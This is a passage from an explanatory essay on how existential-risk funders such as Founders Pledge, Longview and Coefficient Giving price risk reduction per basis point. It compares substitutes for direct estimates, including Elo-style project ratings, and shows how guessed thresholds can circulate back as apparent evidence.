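Even a careful estimate may convince only the person who made it. NunoSempere writes that anyone who estimates each step from a grant to survival has left normal scientific practice and is putting numbers on personal beliefs. Other people need not share those beliefs, and after enough guesses the evaluator may stop trusting the answer too. When he finally published his review, he said he no longer expected such work to be worth the effort, given how funding institutions behave.

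Many effects also depend on what other people do, as with research on resilient foods, and so does the effect of a donation. Longview acknowledged that someone else would have paid for many of the projects its fund supported. A donation to the fund might therefore only free up money for another of Longview's grants, so Townsend had to examine those too.

Finally, an estimate is worth making only if it could change a decision. Another person replying to Eevee guessed that at least the top fifth of organisations in the field would find funding anyway. A good estimate for one of these organisations might have little effect on where money goes.

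### What funders say about their own methods

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) does publish a method for global health. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated the chances that regulators would approve the scanner, use it, and remove lead from the paint market. They expected the project to reduce the world's lead burden by 0.16%, saving about 23,000 years of healthy life.

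Some of those probabilities are guesses too, but researchers have studied how much harm lead does, so they can estimate the last quantity in the chain from data. Coefficient Giving says that it follows similar principles in all its work, but that its methods are most developed for global health. It may skip the full analysis when a grant is very small or hard to model.

Coefficient Giving's grantmakers for catastrophic risks describe a different kind of work in *Day in the Life* (2026). Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, says he asks early on what evidence would be most likely to change his mind. That might lead to a fifteen-minute call with an expert, or a conversation with a project leader who seems to have taken on too much. Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity, may be investigating 6 to 12 grants at once. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, he recommended several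 months of support for a graduate who wanted to move into the field. He spent nearly two months on a proposal for a fellowship on AI and biology, testing its assumptions, asking colleagues about the organisers' record and considering how the fellowship could do harm.

None of the three grantmakers interviewed mentions calculating how much a grant would lower existential risk. Skipping the calculation seems reasonable when a grant covers a few months of one person's salary, because the result would mostly reflect the grantmaker's opinion of that person. Skipping it is harder to defend for a programme costing tens of millions of dollars.

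The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. It has promised quarterly reports that assess impact, with the first due before the end of the year. Its announcement doesn't explain how it will measure impact.

Giving What We Can evaluates other evaluators instead of individual charities. In 2023, it spent about 10 researcher-days on each evaluator, including planning and correspondence. It found no clear reason to prefer either Longview's fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, so it split its own catastrophic-risk fund's budget equally between them.

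Both of those funds are now closing. Longview Philanthropy says in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that it is closing its fund because a public fund covering several causes needs sustained time and attention, and Longview is better placed to advise major donors. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for evaluation (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). Giving What We Can plans further evaluations in early 2027. Until those are finished, it will hold back at least part of the money it receives from October 2026 onward.

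### Five substitutes

NunoSempere's review considers several ways of choosing projects without estimating their effect on existential risk.

| Substitute | NunoSempere's recommendation | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate outputs | Yes | How much risk each output removes |
| Comparing projects by value | Maybe | Whether any of the projects lowers risk |
| Scoring rubrics | No | How much better a higher score is |
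| Expert intuition | In moderation | Reasoning that outsiders can check |
| Copying other funders | Not really | Independent evidence |

Intermediate outputs include research papers, meetings with policymakers and hours of mentoring. The Center for AI Safety's quality-adjusted research years are an elaborate measure of this kind. Founders Pledge reports that a $250,000 grant to the Pacific Forum helped launch a dialogue between the United States, Russia and China on nuclear weapons and catastrophic risks. An evaluator can check whether the dialogue happened and who took part, but not whether it made war less likely.

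NunoSempere hopes that such outputs rise roughly in line with the final benefit. That is plausible when comparing two similar research fellowships. But an evaluator comparing a dialogue with ten research papers has to decide how much each is worth, which is the judgment that measuring outputs was meant to avoid.

One way to answer that question is to ask several people how much they value different projects relative to one another, then place the projects on a single scale. The answers may conflict. For example, someone might value a treaty campaign at ten fellowships and a fellowship at five papers, which implies that the campaign is worth 50 papers, but say 20 when asked directly. An evaluator can point this out and ask the person to reconsider, but this takes a lot of time. Even consistent answers give only ratios. If an evaluator knew how much risk one project on the scale removed, they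 could use the ratios to calculate the figure for the others, but nobody has such a measurement.

A scoring rubric gives a project points for qualities such as a strong team or a neglected problem, then adds up the points. Animal Charity Evaluators and Charity Entrepreneurship have used this approach outside existential risk. Its main weakness is that a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as good.

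Adding scores also hides failures that multiplying them would reveal. Suppose a rubric gives up to five points each for the size of the risk, the chance of success, and how unlikely the work is to happen without the grant. A project that scores 5, 5 and 0 beats one that scores 3, 3 and 3 by ten points to nine. But if the zero means that somebody else would certainly have done the same work, a grant to the higher-scoring project achieves nothing.

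### Rating projects like chess players

Founders Pledge used to estimate the value of long-term projects directly, in units called Petrov points. The name comes from Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer credited with preventing a nuclear war in 1983 by not acting on a false alarm. One Petrov point was an improvement of a hundred-millionth of a percent in the value of the whole future for each $1 million spent. If all of the improvement came from lower existential risk, one point would equal $1 trillion per basis point of risk reduction, and a project would need 1,000 points to reach $1 billion per basis point.

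Founders Pledge gave up the system because the estimates were irreducibly subjective, outsiders found the unit hard to understand, and every update required another long meeting. Its replacement, which a researcher called Tom Barnes suggested in 2023, adapts the Elo ratings used in chess. Researchers compare two projects at a time, choose the better one and explain why. The winner then takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise:

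*points gained = 32 × (1 − expected chance of winning)*

*expected chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))*

The published example compares two imaginary charities. BioPSA briefs the American government on biological threats, and VaccDev develops vaccines. BioPSA starts with a rating of 1,000 and VaccDev with about 1,156, so BioPSA has a 29% chance of winning the comparison. It wins because it deals with all kinds of biological threats and can influence government spending, and its rating rises by about 23 points.

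Founders Pledge then converts the ratings so that every 200 points means a tenfold difference in impact. BioPSA's converted rating rises from 100 to 130, while VaccDev's falls from 603 to 462. VaccDev still rates more than three times as high as the charity that just beat it. Founders Pledge intentionally limits the effect of each comparison because one comparison is weak evidence, so the ratings need many comparisons to become reliable. A single win can raise a converted rating by at most about 45%, so a new project that is 100 times better than its starting rating would need at least 13 wins in a row to show it. Founders Pledge requires only one comparison and lists the right minimum as an open question.

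Treating a 200-point lead as a tenfold difference in effectiveness is also a choice, since the comparisons would fit a factor of two or a hundred equally well. Under the standard chess formula, a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning, so a project that researchers would prefer about three times in four counts as ten times as effective. Each comparison records which project won but not by how much, so a project that is always slightly better can build up a huge lead.

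The system has advantages over Petrov points because researchers have to defend each result and a new comparison takes much less time than a new estimate. But the researchers decide the results using general rules, such as preferring work that covers many threats, so some of the problems with rubrics remain. The ratings also have no zero point, so a project could come first even if every project on the list raised existential risk.

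### Trusting experts and copying funders

Most grants for reducing existential risk depend on expert judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications mainly to decide whether each one was likely to meet their funding threshold. They have said that the scores were imprecise for grants well above or below it, so the scores can't be used to estimate how much better the best grants were than the average ones.

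Expert judgement is also hard to pass on. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers closed the fund instead of handing over its name because its record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". Giving What We Can similarly decided that it couldn't use its evaluation of the old fund to decide whether to rely on the new one. If the managers had published estimates of what each grant would achieve, their successors could at least have checked the reasoning.

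Much of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses a formula to combine experts' opinions. Evaluators submit their funding priorities, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. An earlier version of this process has distributed over $100 million. The platform lets donors use several experts' opinions without settling their disagreements, but if all the experts are too optimistic, combining their opinions won't correct the error.

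Copying another funder saves even more time. NunoSempere accepts that someone who can't do better than a fund should donate to it, but warns of two problems. Funders who agree on the best project may each wait for the others to pay for it, so they can spend their own money on their second choices. They may also hold back because the others haven't given, wrongly assuming the others know something bad about the project.

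Copying can also form long chains. A donor to Giving What We Can's catastrophic-risk fund relied on Giving What We Can's assessment of Longview. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* notes that Longview sometimes based its own judgement on other funders' evaluations. When Longview announced that its fund was closing, it mentioned Giving What We Can's fund as an option for its donors, but said that it hadn't evaluated that fund in depth and that the fund had been giving some of its money to Longview's. Each organisation was honest about relying on the other, but a donor who saw both recommendations could easily have mistaken them for independent opinions.

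### What a funding threshold means

A funding threshold, the most a funder will pay per basis point, depends on the funder's budget and on what else the money could buy. In global health, for example, GiveWell lowered its bar in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six because it expected to have more money, not because the programmes just below the old bar had become more effective. It estimated that the change might lead to about $90 million in extra grants that year.

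The same is true of existential risk. If a funder's budget doubled and its threshold rose from $100 million to $200 million per basis point, the projects it had already paid for would remove as much risk as before.

People who propose thresholds often answer different questions. NunoSempere separates three of them:

- How much is it worth to prevent extinction?
- At what price does preventing extinction do as much good as the best global health charities?
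- What is the lowest price at which the available projects reduce the risk?

Only the last question helps a funder choose between existential risk projects. He compares this to buying headphones. He once worked out that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but paying that much would have been foolish because he could buy an excellent pair for less than $500.

In 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher interested in how organisations such as Rethink Priorities set priorities, asked forum readers for their funding thresholds and gave his own. He was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million per basis point of existential risk reduced if the estimates were robust, and leaned towards funding urgent ones at $300 million. At $1 billion he leaned slightly against funding the full project but favoured research and seed money. Above $10 billion he was against it.

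A commenter called Khorton started with global health instead. If saving a life costs $5,000 and extinction would kill 7 billion people, one basis point is worth

*0.0001 × 7 billion × $5,000 = $3.5 billion*

NunoSempere's own answer at the time was $70 billion, which also counted future generations, discounted at 5% a year. Without discounting, such figures can become absurd. SoGive, which commissioned his review, calculated that one basis point could be worth £2.5 × 10^55, far more than all the money in the world, if the future is large enough.

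Coefficient Giving's bar for global health is roughly one year of healthy life for every $50. It can be converted in the same way, although Coefficient Giving hasn't published such a conversion. Lewis estimates that people now alive have 247 billion years of life left, so reducing existential risk by one basis point saves 24.7 million years, which is worth about $1.2 billion at that bar.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a figure of $200 trillion per world saved in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which is $20 billion per basis point. The figure came from a deliberately conservative estimate for research on responding faster to new pathogens, and she thought work on AI was more cost-effective. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, $20 billion per basis point is $25,000 per life, about five times Khorton's $5,000. At that price, existential risk work beats the best global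 health charities only if future people also count. NunoSempere points out that a funder could accept this comparison and still expect to find a much cheaper way to reduce risk by a basis point.

### Two bounds

NunoSempere tries to avoid relying on gut feeling by calculating one price that funders should gladly pay and another that they should refuse.

The lower bound starts from the idea that spending all the money available for reducing existential risk would be worthwhile if it eliminated the risk. He estimates that $3 billion to $15 billion is available and that the risk over roughly the next century is 7% to 30%. Using the geometric midpoints of both ranges gives

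*$6.7 billion ÷ 1,450 basis points = $4.6 million per basis point*

His simulation has a mean of $5.4 million and a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He thinks funders should be eager to support any project that costs less than this.

This argument applies to the funders as a group. A small donor who knows of a project at $1 million per basis point should fund it first. The bound rises with the amount of money available, and NunoSempere's range is several years old. The Transformative AI Fund's announcement cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. If $37 billion of it went to reducing existential risk, that money alone would raise the bound to about $26 million per basis point.

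For the upper bound, he imagines the largest effort that humanity could realistically organise against a threat such as misaligned AI. It would employ 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and lower the risk from 100% to zero. With geometric midpoints, that is

*32 million people × $63,000 × 16 years ÷ 10,000 basis points = $3.2 billion per basis point*

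He gives a figure of about $3 billion, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. He argues that if a project costs more than this, the same approach couldn't eliminate the danger even if all of humanity worked on it, which strongly suggests that the project is inefficient. He concedes that this isn't a strict logical limit for small donors, who might care more about the future or coordinate better than whole societies do.

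The assumption that catastrophe is otherwise certain makes a big difference. If the same effort eliminated a risk of 14.5%, the midpoint he uses for the lower bound, it would cost about $22 billion per basis point. A project costing $10 billion per basis point would fail his test, even though humanity could afford to remove the whole 14.5% at that price. Of the two headline figures, the $5.4 million is a mean, while the $3 billion is close to the median. The mean for the upper bound is $6.6 billion.

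The higher bound, $3 billion, is more than 500 times the lower one, $5.4 million. NunoSempere suggests comparing projects that fall between them with AI safety research, for which his model gives a median of about $27 million per basis point. That comparison uses an estimated effect, so it brings back the uncertainty that the bounds were meant to avoid.

| Threshold | Per basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
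| NunoSempere, lower bound | $5.4 million | All available money divided by all the risk |
| Zhang | $100 million–$1 billion | Judgement about available grants |
| SoGive | £750 million (about $1 billion) | Median of forum answers |
| NunoSempere, upper bound | $3 billion | Largest realistic effort by humanity |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | Present lives at $5,000 each |
| Cotra | $20 billion | Conservative estimate for pandemic research |
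| NunoSempere in 2021 | $70 billion | Present and discounted future lives |

### How a guess can return as evidence

Several of these numbers depend on one another. Zhang said he worked backwards from a project he declined to name, which people had first rejected and later supported. He then adjusted the figure for his own possible bias and for how much money might arrive later. According to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa later wrote a private document that used Zhang's estimate to derive prices for many things effective altruists value.

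This can mislead. Suppose someone accepts a price of $300 million per basis point and thinks a $300,000 fellowship is fairly priced. The fellowship must then reduce existential risk by a thousandth of a basis point, or 0.1 microdooms. A later reader who finds the 0.1 microdooms without its origin divides $300,000 by it and gets $300 million per basis point. This only reverses the first calculation, so it doesn't confirm the original price, though it may appear to.

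SoGive's threshold has a similar weakness. It tentatively proposed £750 million, the median of individual estimates that included Zhang's and several replies to his question. In one of those replies, William Kiely warned that he was using a "wrong method". He started from Benjamin Todd's expectation that Long-Term Future Fund grants were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants, and calculated that a basis point of risk reduction would have to cost $34 million to $340 million for that to be true. Todd's belief therefore counted towards SoGive's median without any new evidence about what the grants had achieved. SoGive said that the figures weren't robust enough for the most important decisions and recommended a survey of funders, charities and experts.

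The way people ask the question can also change the answer. Zach Stein-Perlman first thought that $50 million of well-directed money could buy a basis point. He then asked himself whether he would take that money away from existing work in exchange for one basis point, and lowered his figure to about $25 million without having learned anything new about any project.

In September 2022 Zhang added a warning to his answer. He still didn't think his numbers were crazy, partly because other people had reached similar ones independently. But he worried that too much later writing and too many large decisions would rely on them and set off an information cascade, in which people copy one another's conclusions instead of checking the evidence. He also now saw more reasons to think that reducing existential risk costs more than he had guessed.
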